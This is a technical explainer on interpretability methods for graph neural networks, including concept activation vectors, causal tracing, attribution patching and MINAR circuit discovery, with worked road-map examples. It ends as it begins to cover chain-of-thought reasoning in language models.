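At the last layer before sum or mean pooling, a map of $S_u$ is useless. The class score depends on the node vectors only through their total, so the derivative is the same at every node, whether the atom is in the ring or far from it. We can multiply $S_u$ by $v_C \cdot h_u$, which measures how strongly the concept is present at the node, or compute $S_u$ at an earlier round, where the nodes differ because their messages reach the output by different routes. Scores from an earlier round show where strengthening the concept would raise the class score most, which could be at a node that doesn't have the concept.

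For edges, we can use the concept score $c = v_C \cdot g$, where $g$ is the pooled vector. Its derivative with respect to an edge mask $\omega_{ij}$ shows how much the edge helps the network to register the concept. This still doesn't involve the prediction. The connection comes from splitting the ordinary edge gradient into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \omega_{ij}} = \big(\nabla_g\, y \cdot v_C\big)\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial \omega_{ij}} \;+\; r_{ij}$$

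The first term is the part of the edge's influence that passes through the concept. It is the sensitivity to the concept multiplied by the edge's effect on the concept score. The remainder $r_{ij}$ passes through directions perpendicular to the CAV.

For example, if the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the toxicity score is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The table compares two edges.

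| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the pooled vector | (1, 2) | (4, −3) |
| Effect on the concept score | 2.2 | 0 |
| Influence through the concept | 4.4 | 0 |
| Remaining influence | −0.4 | 5 |
| Ordinary edge gradient | 4 | 5 |

Edge B has the larger gradient, but none of its influence passes through the concept. Edge A accounts for all of the concept's role in the prediction. A plain saliency map would rank B first without showing this difference.

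This split follows from the chain rule, but its usefulness on real graphs is an open question. It inherits the weaknesses of edge gradients and of the CAV. If the CAV mostly represents size, the "influence through the concept" is mostly influence through size. Researchers have tested methods with a similar aim on images. *ConEx* (2026) turns CAVs into saliency maps that show where a concept appears in a picture. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces a concept back to the parts of the network that compute it.

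### A concept that no classifier can find

A CAV can only exist if the node vectors contain information about the concept. In ordinary message passing, they sometimes can't.

One graph has six nodes in a single cycle, and another has six nodes in two separate triangles. Every node starts with the value 1, and in each round it replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. Every node has two neighbours, so all values are 2 after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three. The nodes in both graphs would also stay identical to each other with any other message and update functions, because nodes that all have the same vector before a round receive the same two messages and so have the same vector afterwards.

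The concept "lies in a triangle" is true of every node in one graph and false of every node in the other, but all twelve vectors are identical. A classifier must therefore give the same output for all of them, and it is right for exactly half. More data, more rounds or a non-linear classifier would not help. Pooling would not help either, because both graphs have six nodes. For the same reason, a chemist's network cannot distinguish one six-membered carbon ring from two separate three-membered carbon rings when every carbon has two hydrogens.

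The network calculates its prediction from the same vectors, so this failure means the prediction can't depend on the difference between these two graphs. A TCAV score for triangles would therefore be meaningless here.

Different starting features can remove the limit. Suppose we mark one node with a 1 and all others with a 0, and again add up neighbours' values. In a triangle, the marked node holds 0 after one round, 2 after two and 2 after three. In the six-cycle it holds 0, 2 and 0, because a walk of three steps can't return to its starting point. The third round therefore separates the two graphs. We could also supply the number of triangles at each node as an input feature, but then finding that number inside the network would be unsurprising.

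Real graphs have varied features, so a classifier for "lies in a triangle" can often find a signal, but that signal may only correlate with triangles. In a social network, people in triangles tend to have more friends, so a classifier could reach high accuracy from the number of friends alone. Testing it on pairs like the six-cycle and the two triangles would expose this, because every node in both graphs has two neighbors.

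A similar problem affects Crabbé and van der Schaar's molecule experiment. Their network receives the atoms and which of them share a bond, but not the type of bond. One of their concepts is a double bond between nitrogen and oxygen. The network can infer this only from the surrounding atoms, such as how many other neighbours the nitrogen has, so a CAV for this concept is a direction for those surroundings rather than the bond itself.

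### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone has collected examples for. Several methods instead look for groups in the node vectors, and people then name the groups.

*GCExplainer* (2021) groups the node vectors into clusters and displays the surroundings of typical nodes from each cluster. If most of these surroundings share a pattern, the cluster is a candidate concept. On the mutation data, two clusters showed ring-like structures, but the examples in one came only from mutagenic molecules and those in the other only from harmless ones. Naming both clusters "ring" would hide a difference that matters to the prediction. Vectors near the end of a network already contain information about its prediction, so clusters can reflect the predicted class as much as the structure.

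The clusters consist of nodes, so explaining a prediction about a whole molecule takes a further step. *GCExplainer* assigns each atom to its concept and then considers what the concepts contribute. In one displayed example, the most common concept covered 33 of 53 atoms. But a common concept isn't necessarily influential, and one that covers this much of a molecule does little to narrow down the cause. The nitro group, which chemists associate with mutations, appeared in only one displayed subgraph. A natural next step would be to use each cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV, which would test whether the prediction responds to that concept.

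*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) builds such concepts into message passing. One test used graphs that contain a "house", a square of four nodes with a fifth as the roof. The two nodes in the middle of the house have the same role within it, but one of them also connects to the rest of the graph. Their concept codes differed only in the last digit. This is reasonable because their neighbourhoods differ, but it means that one human concept can correspond to several codes. The individual digits had no meaning of their own and only identified the cluster.

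A single neuron can also serve as a concept detector. This is the special case of a CAV in which one entry is 1 and all others are 0. It is simpler to describe, but nothing in particular makes a network store a concept in one neuron instead of spreading it across several.

### Building the concepts into the network

We can also design a network so that we know from the start where it represents each concept. A *concept bottleneck* forces the network to predict concepts chosen by people and to calculate its conclusion from those predictions alone. For example, a network might calculate toxicity as 0.9 times its score for a nitro group plus 0.4 times its score for a chlorine atom. If both scores are 1, anyone can calculate by hand that the nitro group contributes 0.9 of the total 1.3.

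Only the last step becomes transparent, as with an argument graph written by a language model. The network might recognise the nitro group from atoms elsewhere in the molecule that often accompany it. Nicolson and colleagues cite an image study in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted concepts from regions far from the object. The training data also need labels for every concept, which are easier to produce for molecules than for photographs because a program can search a molecule for a known group of atoms.

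*Concept whitening* is less restrictive. It transforms a layer's activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference a variance of 0.4. Whitening divides the sum by √3.6 ≈ 1.90 and the difference by √0.4 ≈ 0.63, which gives two uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1.

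However, the difference is now stretched three times as much as the sum, along with any noise in it. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, no rotation can separate them, so the axis labelled "ring" would represent both the ring and whatever always occurs with it.

### Disagreement between layers

Suppose a CAV passes all the checks above. Another layer of the same network may still give a different answer.

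Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if moving along one in an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as moving along the other in a later layer. They prove that this requires the layers in between to be linear, apart from a possible repeating component that would have to match the CAV. With a single ReLU, for example, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 doesn't change it, so no single step in the later layer can match both cases.

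They tested the consequences on artificial images of coloured shapes. The concept "cross" could be recognised from the activations with over 93% accuracy in every layer, but for one class, the TCAV score in one layer indicated that crosses make the class more likely, and the score in the next layer indicated the opposite. To measure how often this happens, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0, if the layers split evenly, to 1, if all layers agreed on the direction. The average was 0.841 on the artificial images and 0.868 on photographs. Severe disagreement was uncommon, but 23% of the pairs on artificial images and 14% on photographs scored 0.5 or less.

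They recommend calculating CAVs for several layers. In a graph network, the layers also differ in how far information has travelled. The opposite atom in a six-membered ring is three steps away, so after two rounds of message passing an atom's vector contains no information from it. A CAV for "in a six-membered ring" taken from the second round therefore has to be based on indirect evidence such as atom types and degrees. If it gives a different result from a CAV taken from the fourth round, the later one is more trustworthy, and averaging the two would make little sense.

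### Entangled concepts

Two concepts are entangled when the CAV for one also separates examples of the other. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training a network on images in which the only red shapes were triangles, then testing the class "striped triangles". The TCAV score for red was high, although colour has nothing to do with the class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on redness. The CAV for red pointed partly in the direction for triangles. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common in training, only stripes and triangles scored high in several layers.

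Mutually exclusive concepts also become entangled. A shape can have only one colour, and the CAV for red pointed partly away from those for blue and green. CAVs for chemical elements are likely to be entangled in the same way, since no atom is both carbon and nitrogen.

Molecular concepts can be entangled by definition. Two of the four concepts that Crabbé and van der Schaar used are "nitroso", which is any double bond between nitrogen and oxygen, and "nitroso-type", which is such a bond with a second oxygen attached to the nitrogen. Every molecule with "nitroso-type" therefore also has "nitroso", so a high TCAV score for one would not show which of them the network uses.

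A simple check is to calculate the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. In the example with unmatched counterexamples, the CAV for rings, (0.93, 0.37), has a similarity of 0.93 to the direction for size, (1, 0). Subtracting the size component leaves (0, 0.37), which rescales to (0, 1), the correct ring direction. This works only if we already suspect size and have a reliable direction for it.

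Kim and colleagues suggest relative CAVs, which replace the random inputs with examples of a related concept. Comparing molecules that have six-membered rings with molecules that have five-membered rings cancels whatever the two groups share. The resulting CAV can only be used to test which ring matters more. They also sorted images by their similarity to a CAV to check its meaning. For the concept "CEO", the most similar pictures of stripes were pinstripes. Sorting molecules in the same way would reveal a CAV that mostly represents size, because the largest molecules would come first.

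### Variation between random sets

CAVs also depend on which random inputs are in the comparison set. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random inputs. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and combinations of images and text, but did not test graphs. Their analysis also keeps the concept examples fixed. For a rare motif with only 20 known examples, the choice of those 20 may affect the CAV more than the choice of random inputs.

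Surprisingly, the TCAV score often doesn't become more stable as the CAV does. If an input has a sensitivity close to 0, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign and so change whether the input counts toward the score. If the concept is truly neutral, each input's sensitivity remains equally likely to be positive or negative, however precise the CAV becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random inputs into several modestly sized sets, calculating a TCAV score for each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

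Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the opposite, which is to use all inputs for a single CAV. They then replace the votes with a smooth score:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs in the class, $S_i$ is the sensitivity of input $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across random choices of examples. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at 0. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises. With $\kappa = 1$, each term estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

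Suppose three molecules have sensitivities of 0.1, −0.1 and 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. The smooth terms are 0.69, 0.31 and 1.00, which also average 0.67. If new random examples change the first sensitivity to −0.05, the TCAV score drops to 0.33, but the smooth score falls only to 0.57.

The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different scores. Averaging over several sets is better than relying on one when we count signs, but splitting the inputs wastes information when we use the smooth score. Schnoor and colleagues prove that a suitable $\kappa$ gives the same expected score as averaging over several sets, with no more variance. For a single input, they calculate that the variance falls by about a third. The proof assumes that the CAVs follow a normal distribution with a known covariance, and the experiments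 used photographs of birds.

A stable score can still be wrong. If the molecules in every random set are smaller than those in the concept set, using more inputs and runs only measures the effect of size more precisely. For graphs, choosing comparable counterexamples should therefore come before reducing variance.

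## How does causal tracing work on a graph network?

A CAV shows whether a prediction responds when activations move in a certain direction, but real inputs may never move them that way. Causal tracing instead copies activations that the network produced on another input. It needs only two versions of the same graph that lead to different conclusions, not a collection of concept examples.

### Three runs

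Meng and colleagues traced the fact about the Space Needle by running a language model three times. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the general procedure. In the *clean run*, the model processes the original input and we store its internal states. In the *corrupted run*, we change the part of the input that the answer depends on. In the *patched run*, the model processes the corrupted input, but we overwrite one state with its stored clean value. If this restores the clean answer, that state carries enough information to produce it.

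In a GNN, every state belongs to a node and a round, so we can calculate one effect for each combination:

$$E(v,k) = \frac{\hat{y}\big(G';\ h_v^{(k)} \leftarrow \text{clean}\big) - \hat{y}(G')}{\hat{y}(G) - \hat{y}(G')}$$

Here $G$ is the original graph and $G'$ is the corrupted one. The arrow means we overwrite node $v$'s vector after round $k$ and let the network recompute all later rounds. An effect of 0 means the answer did not change, and an effect of 1 means the overwrite fully restored the clean answer. To measure the effect of a message, we overwrite only what node $u$ sends to node $v$ in round $k$.

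On the road map, we can corrupt the input by raising the weight of s→a from 2 to 6. The route through a then has length 9, so the shortest distance rises from 5 to 6. After the first round, a holds 6 instead of 2, while b holds 4 in both runs. Restoring a's value to 2 gives a shortest distance of min(2 + 3, 4 + 2) = 5, so the effect is 1.

| Restored in the corrupted run | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
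| a after round 1 | 5 | 1 |
| b after round 1 | 6 | 0 |
| a after round 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Message s→a in round 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Message a→t in round 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Message a→t in round 2 | 5 | 1 |

Restoring a after the second round is too late, because t has already used a's first-round value. The effects therefore show both when and where the information passed.

Restoring node states is not always enough. If we raise a→t from 3 to 7 instead, the answer again rises to 6, but every node has the same first-round state in both runs, so restoring those states has no effect. Only restoring the second-round message from a, or t's final state, brings the answer back to 5. A GNN can use the edge features again in every round, whereas a language model's input enters only at the beginning, so restoring every state after one layer always restores the answer.

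Restoring a single message also gives more detail than restoring the whole node when the node has several outgoing edges. In the earlier example with x, y and z, node m held (5, 6), sent the 5 through p and the 6 through q, and the target added them to get 11. If we corrupt the input so that m holds (0, 0), restoring m brings back all 11, while restoring only its message to p brings back 5 and restoring only its message to q brings back 6. The equivalent for language models is *path patching*, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes as letting a patch affect only one target component.

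### Choosing the corruption

In the first experiment, b supplied the corrupted answer of 6 but had an effect of 0, because its state was the same in both runs and restoring it changed nothing. Causal tracing finds only the states through which the difference between the two inputs affects the answer. If we instead lower s→b from 4 to 1, the answer falls to 3. Restoring b then brings it back to 5, while restoring a does nothing. The clean run is the same in both experiments, but the important node is a in the first and b in the second.

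The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Meng and colleagues used random noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with substituting a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", using 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI. With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16. With substitution, the peak was much weaker, and across different settings the noise peak was two to five times higher.

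They suspect that noise pushes the model into states outside its normal range. In a task about identifying people in a sentence, one attention head that normally helps appeared to harm the answer under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They therefore recommend replacement, but do not claim that the results with noise are false.

On a graph, replacement means swapping one plausible feature for another, such as a different road length or chemical element. Adding noise instead could change the length of s→b from 4 to −3, making the shortest distance −1. A network with minimum aggregation would select this impossible route, and the trace would show how the network handles negative road lengths.

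Structure is harder to corrupt than features. Suppose the corrupted graph lacks the edge a→t. We can't restore the clean run's message along that edge, because the edge doesn't exist in the corrupted run. Restoring a's state has no effect either, because a can no longer reach t, so the trace would give a score of 0 to a node that the clean answer depends on. If we instead copy from the corrupted run into the clean one, there is no message along a→t to copy. We would have to invent a replacement, which again raises the question of what counts as an absent edge.

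*MINAR* (He et al.) avoids this by changing only node and edge features, so every state in one run has a counterpart in the other. It suggests that changing the structure might be worthwhile for purely structural tasks, such as finding an edge whose removal would disconnect the graph. On a road map, we can make the edge a→t very long, which has the same effect as deleting it but leaves a message to restore. Other networks may not have a feature value that means "no edge".

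The choice of output measure can also hide effects. For a network that predicts classes, Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two classes' raw scores instead of the probability of one class. If that probability is already 0.01 in the corrupted run, restoring a harmful state can lower it by at most 0.01, so the harm is easy to miss.

### When either route is enough

Suppose we lower b→t from 2 to 1. Both routes now have length 5, since 2 + 3 = 4 + 1. We can corrupt a by raising s→a to 6, and b by raising s→b to 8.

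| Run | a after round 1 | b after round 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrupt a | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrupt b | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Corrupt both | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Corrupt both, restore a | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Corrupt both, restore b | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Restoring either node after corrupting both brings back the answer 5, so each node is sufficient and neither is necessary. Corrupting only one node at a time would instead suggest that neither matters.

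*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes this case as an OR gate. Denoising, which restores clean states in a corrupted run, finds both inputs of the gate, but noising, which inserts corrupted states into a clean run, misses them. The reverse holds for an AND gate, such as the neuron that activates only when both "Nobel" and "Peace" are present.

The original road map, with b→t at 2, also contains an AND gate, because the answer 5 depends on both a short road into a and a short road out of it. If we raise s→a to 6 and a→t to 7, the answer becomes 6. Restoring only a's state gives a route through a of 2 + 7 = 9, and restoring only the weight of a→t gives 6 + 3 = 9, so neither brings back 5. But corrupting either one in the clean run raises the answer to 6. One graph can therefore require both the restoration and corruption tests, depending on which parts we compare.

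Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these problems to the philosophy of causation. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, the bottle breaks even without one of the throws. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller recommends using both noising and denoising, and testing combinations of parts where possible.

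Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of such a model's components usually add up, so each one remains measurable. Minimum aggregation makes overdetermination more likely, because a tie is enough to hide both routes. A network that adds up messages can have the same problem when we look only at the final answer, as with the two routes to Oliver Hardy's nationality. Removing either route still lowers the score, so measuring the score is safer than counting changed answers.

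A related problem is *preemption*, where one cause keeps another from having an effect. On the original road map, lengthening s→a by 4 raises the answer by only 1, because the route through b takes over. Language models can contain similar backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a result in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss from removing a component. This makes the removed component look less important than it was.

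To find the backup, we can corrupt the known cause first and repeat the search. With s→a at 6, raising s→b to 8 increases the answer from 6 to 9. In the clean run, the same change to s→b has no effect. The computation needed to test every pair this way grows quickly. A graph with 200 nodes and two rounds has 400 node states, which form 79,800 pairs. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which adds one component at a time and so may still miss combinations.

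A cause can also affect an intermediate step without affecting the final outcome, even when that step affects the outcome. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, in the example with x, y and z, changing x changes m, and changing m can change q, but changing x never changes q. We therefore can't combine separate tests of x→m and m→q into a claim about the whole route. We have to corrupt x and measure what happens at q.

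### Attribution patching

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every state it restores. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from a derivative instead:

$$L(\text{patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is a clean activation, $z'$ is its corrupted value, and $L$ measures the output. This formula estimates noising, since it starts from the clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the edges of a language model's computation graph and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges.

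The road map shows how inaccurate derivative-based estimates can be. In the first experiment, a's first-round state changes from 2 to 6, and the derivative of the answer with respect to that state is 1 in the clean run. The estimated change is therefore 4, but the true change is 1 because the route through b limits the increase. If we start from the corrupted run and estimate the effect of restoring a, the derivative is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the true change is −1.

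*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reduces this problem with EAP-IG, which averages derivatives at several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. As s→a falls from 6 to 2, the derivative is 0 above 3 and 1 below it, so the exact average is ¼. Multiplying this by −4, the change in s→a, gives the correct change of −1. With only five evenly spaced steps, the number the paper uses, two of the five points are below 3 and the estimate is −1.6. With 20 steps it is about −1.

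Attribution patching can still be useful when its estimates are inaccurate. On a small language model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Yet their method, EAP, was better overall at recovering previously identified circuits than ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by actual patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that a circuit can contain most of the expected components and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. In their tests on six tasks, EAP-IG circuits reproduced that behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits.

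Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, not to the component itself. They propose a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the ordinary estimate. A score near 0 means that curvature should hardly affect the estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For components with high scores, they add the second-order term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ as a correction, in several smaller steps if the change is large. On a language model with eight billion parameters, the multi-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

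The reliability score assumes that the output changes smoothly between the two activations. This assumption often fails in a GNN with minimum aggregation. On the road map, the second derivative with respect to a's state is 0 everywhere except at the tie, where it doesn't exist. The score is therefore 0, the best possible value, even though the estimate is four times too large. Networks with ReLU have the same kind of sharp corner. For both kinds of network, a safer method is to make a shortlist with attribution patching and then measure the effects on that list by actual patching.

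### From one graph to a circuit

Causal tracing on the road map shows which nodes and messages carried the answer. MINAR (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning), which He and colleagues released in February 2026, looks for connections between neurons that carry out the same task on many graphs. As far as the researchers know, it is the first attempt to find circuits automatically in GNNs.

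Because a GNN uses the same neurons at every node, one connection between two neurons gets a score at each node of the input graph. MINAR averages these scores:

$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ is the clean activation of neuron $i$ at node $v$, $z_i'^{\,v}$ is the corrupted one, $\psi_j$ is the receiving neuron, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the clean and corrupted outputs. MINAR then averages over many graphs and takes the absolute value.

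The index $j$ is important. One electronic copy of the paper has $\psi_i$, the sending neuron, in the first version of the formula, but $\psi_j$, the receiving neuron, in the explanation beside it and in the later formulas. The earlier papers support $\psi_j$. Syed and colleagues take the derivative with respect to the activation on the edge, and Hanna and colleagues take it with respect to the receiving component's input. These are equivalent in their language models because a component's input is the plain sum of everything sent to it.

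Between two neurons, though, the connection also multiplies the activation by a weight $W_{ij}$. The first-order effect of corrupting that connection alone is

$$(z_i' - z_i)\, W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (\text{input of } j)}$$

MINAR's formula does not show the weight, and the accompanying text refers to neuron $j$'s output instead of its input. Suppose corruption raises neuron $i$'s activation by 1. Neuron $i$ connects to $j$ with weight 2 and to $k$ with weight 0, and the network adds $j$ and $k$.

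| Score uses the derivative with respect to | i→j | i→k |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | 2 | 2 |
| The receiver, without the weight | 1 | 1 |
| The receiver, with the weight | 2 | 0 |
| True effect | 2 | 0 |

The sender's derivative mixes the effects of all its outgoing connections, so it can't distinguish between them. Leaving out the weight gives an unused connection the same score as a used one. This may matter little in a very sparse network, where most unused neurons neither change nor affect the output, but it could matter in a denser one.

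To turn scores into a circuit, MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit. Among the paths that run through this connection from the network's input to its output, it finds the one with the highest total score and adds the whole path to the circuit. It repeats this up to a chosen number of times, $K$. Each search is fast because the model computation graph has no cycles.

Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave fragments that receive no input or never reach the output. Selecting complete paths from input to output prevents this, so the circuit can always run on its own. However, these paths may include weak connections, and a high total score doesn't prove that information travels along the whole path. The circuit therefore needs to be tested by running it alone and by running the network without it.

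### The Bellman-Ford circuit

He and colleagues first applied MINAR to the two-layer network that performs two Bellman-Ford steps. They trained it on a few graphs with up to six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. For the corrupted inputs, they set all edge weights to 0 and swapped the starting values, so that the source began at 1000 and every other node at 0. This removes the information needed for the task, but it also makes the inputs very different from a normal road map.

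MINAR found a circuit of 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the smallest circuit that the theory of Nerem and colleagues allows. A second network, trained to predict both distances and whether each node is reachable from the source, had a circuit of 11 of its 18,432 connections.

| | Full network | Circuit alone | Without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, distance loss | 0.0578 | 0.0545 | 21,870.68 |
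| Second network, distance loss | 0.0519 | 0.0499 | 58,038.17 |
| Second network, reachability accuracy | 1.00 | 0.9831 | 0.8198 |

The distance loss adds up $|1 - \text{true}/\text{predicted}|$ over the nodes within two steps of the source, then averages over graphs. The circuits are sufficient, since they predict distances slightly better than the full networks, and necessary, since the predicted distances are useless without them. The huge losses are less informative than they look because a single prediction near zero can inflate the total. If the true distance is 5 and the network predicts 0.001, that one node adds 4,999 to the loss.

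The first network is also an easy test for attribution patching. Training penalised every non-zero weight, so few large weights remained. Ranking connections by weight size, without any clean or corrupted runs, found the same ten. The only method that didn't was *WeightGrad*, which uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and needed 12 connections. The experiment shows that MINAR can recover a known circuit, but not that patching was necessary to find it.

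Four more training runs from different starting weights produced circuits that did the same calculation with different neurons. The neurons are therefore specific to each trained network, but the calculation may be more general. The circuit also shrank during training, from 73 connections after 1,000 passes through the training data to 31 after 2,000 and ten by 3,000. The network already worked well on large graphs after the first 1,000 passes.

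In another version, the nodes had no edges to themselves, so the minimum over incoming messages did not include a node's own previous estimate. The network had to learn that comparison, and its circuit grew to 17 connections. The weights inside showed how it did this:

$$\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

where $x$ is the best estimate from the neighbours and $y$ is the node's own. If $x$ is 6 and $y$ is 5, the result is 6 − 1 = 5. If $x$ is 4, ReLU gives 0 and the result is 4. The learned weights only approximate this formula, but they are close enough to identify the step. A saliency map of the road map could not have shown it.

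### A shortcut that testing missed

The second network was supposed to learn reachability by breadth-first search (BFS), which spreads outwards from the source one step at a time and marks each node it reaches. It received a separate input feature for this, with a 1 at the source and a 0 everywhere else. The circuit, however, was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The network calculated reachability from its internal distance estimate $d$:

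$$\text{reachability score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\, d$$

A positive score means "reachable". An unreached node starts at 1000, so its distance estimate is large and its score is far below zero. The network therefore checks whether the distance is small instead of searching for a connection.

This rule would fail for a node that is reachable but very far away, because the score changes sign at $d \approx 9.04$. If $d$ were the distance itself, a node at distance 10 would count as unreachable, but the actual limit depends on how the network scales distances internally. The full network scored 1.00 on a test set with many graphs much larger than those used in training, so accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut. Given this circuit, a more useful test would include reachable nodes at increasing distances.

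### Seven tasks in one network

The road networks were small and unusually sparse. He and colleagues then trained one GNN on seven algorithms, with a shared core of 99,712 connections. Besides BFS and Bellman-Ford, the tasks were depth-first search (DFS), Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, Prim's algorithm for connecting all nodes at the lowest total cost, finding *articulation points* (nodes whose removal would disconnect a graph), and finding *bridges* (edges whose removal would do the same).

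The network had not learned all of the algorithms well. On test graphs with 80 nodes, its accuracy was 98.25% for BFS but only 48.18% for Prim's algorithm and 36.42% for DFS. A circuit can still describe how the network reaches its answers, including the wrong ones, but we should not assume that the circuit implements the textbook algorithm.

One experiment compared four ways of scoring connections, using a combined measure of whether each circuit was necessary and sufficient. WeightGrad and the two forms of attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG, did better than ranking by weight size on most tasks. WeightGrad frequently beat both EAP and EAP-IG, although it is simpler and had been the weakest method on the Bellman-Ford network.

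The formulas offer a possible explanation. WeightGrad multiplies the sender's activation by the derivative at the receiver's input. If corruption changes the sender's activation to 0, attribution patching with the weight included gives the same product multiplied by $-W_{ij}$. He and colleagues corrupted these graphs by setting every input feature to 0. This may have brought many activations close to 0, in which case the two scores would contain much of the same information. Comparing the scores under less drastic corruptions would show whether attribution patching has an advantage when the original and corrupted inputs differ in only one respect.

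The circuits for related tasks overlapped. Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford shared many connections, as did DFS, articulation points and bridges. This fits the idea that the network reuses parts for similar algorithms. But the first three tasks also had the same features removed: the source marker, the node positions and the edge weights. Some of their overlap could come from connections that read those features. This can't easily explain the overlap in the second group, because DFS had the same features removed as BFS, including a source marker that the other two tasks don't have.

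The corruption is least suitable for articulation points and bridges, because it removes only the node positions and the correct answer depends only on the graph's structure. The positions may help the network tell similar nodes apart, so the circuits probably show how it uses them. The circuits don't directly show how the network detects that part of the graph would become disconnected.

### What averaging over nodes removes

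MINAR needs one score per connection because it looks for a circuit that works on every graph. Averaging the scores across nodes hides which input nodes mattered. On the road map, a neuron that holds the first-round distance estimate changes only at a, where its attribution-patching score is 4. Its scores at s, b and t are 0, so its average is 1. A neuron with a score of 1 at all four nodes would have the same average.

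Positive and negative scores can also cancel. If a connection raises the loss by 3 at one node and lowers it by 3 at another, its average score is 0, even though it affects both. MINAR takes absolute values only after averaging, so this connection could disappear from the ranking. Taking them before averaging would keep it, but would also give more weight to small, inconsistent effects.

We can keep every score, but a graph with 200 nodes and a network with 18,240 connections produce 3,648,000 of them, which are hard to read. To find out which nodes mattered, we can add up $(z' - z)\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z$ over the numbers in one node's vector after a given round. This sum is the attribution-patching estimate for that node's whole state, and we can compute it from the same forward and backward passes. On the road map, the estimate after the first round is 4 for node a and 0 for node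 b. This identifies the right node but still overstates its true effect, which is 1.

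## Can the same tools show which steps of a language model's reasoning mattered?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, the average response to a hard mathematics problem had 144 sentences, and the model could draw on any earlier sentence when writing the next. Such a text can be treated as a graph of sentences, where an edge means that one sentence changes the probability of a later one. Unlike the bonds of a molecule, these edges are estimates, and 144 sentences have 10,296 possible edges.

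The easiest way to find edges is to look for them in the text. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits a chain at words such as "therefore" and "however", then uses a small language model to label each pair of steps with a type of dependency and a strength from 0 to 10. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a finer scheme with eight types of node and 14 types of edge. Pairs of human annotators who applied the scheme independently agreed closely, but the best language model tested had an F1 score of only 0.646 on edges, where 1 would mean no missing or false edges.

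Edges like these describe the argument as a reader would understand it. To find out what the model used, we have to change something and measure the effect.

### Thought Anchors

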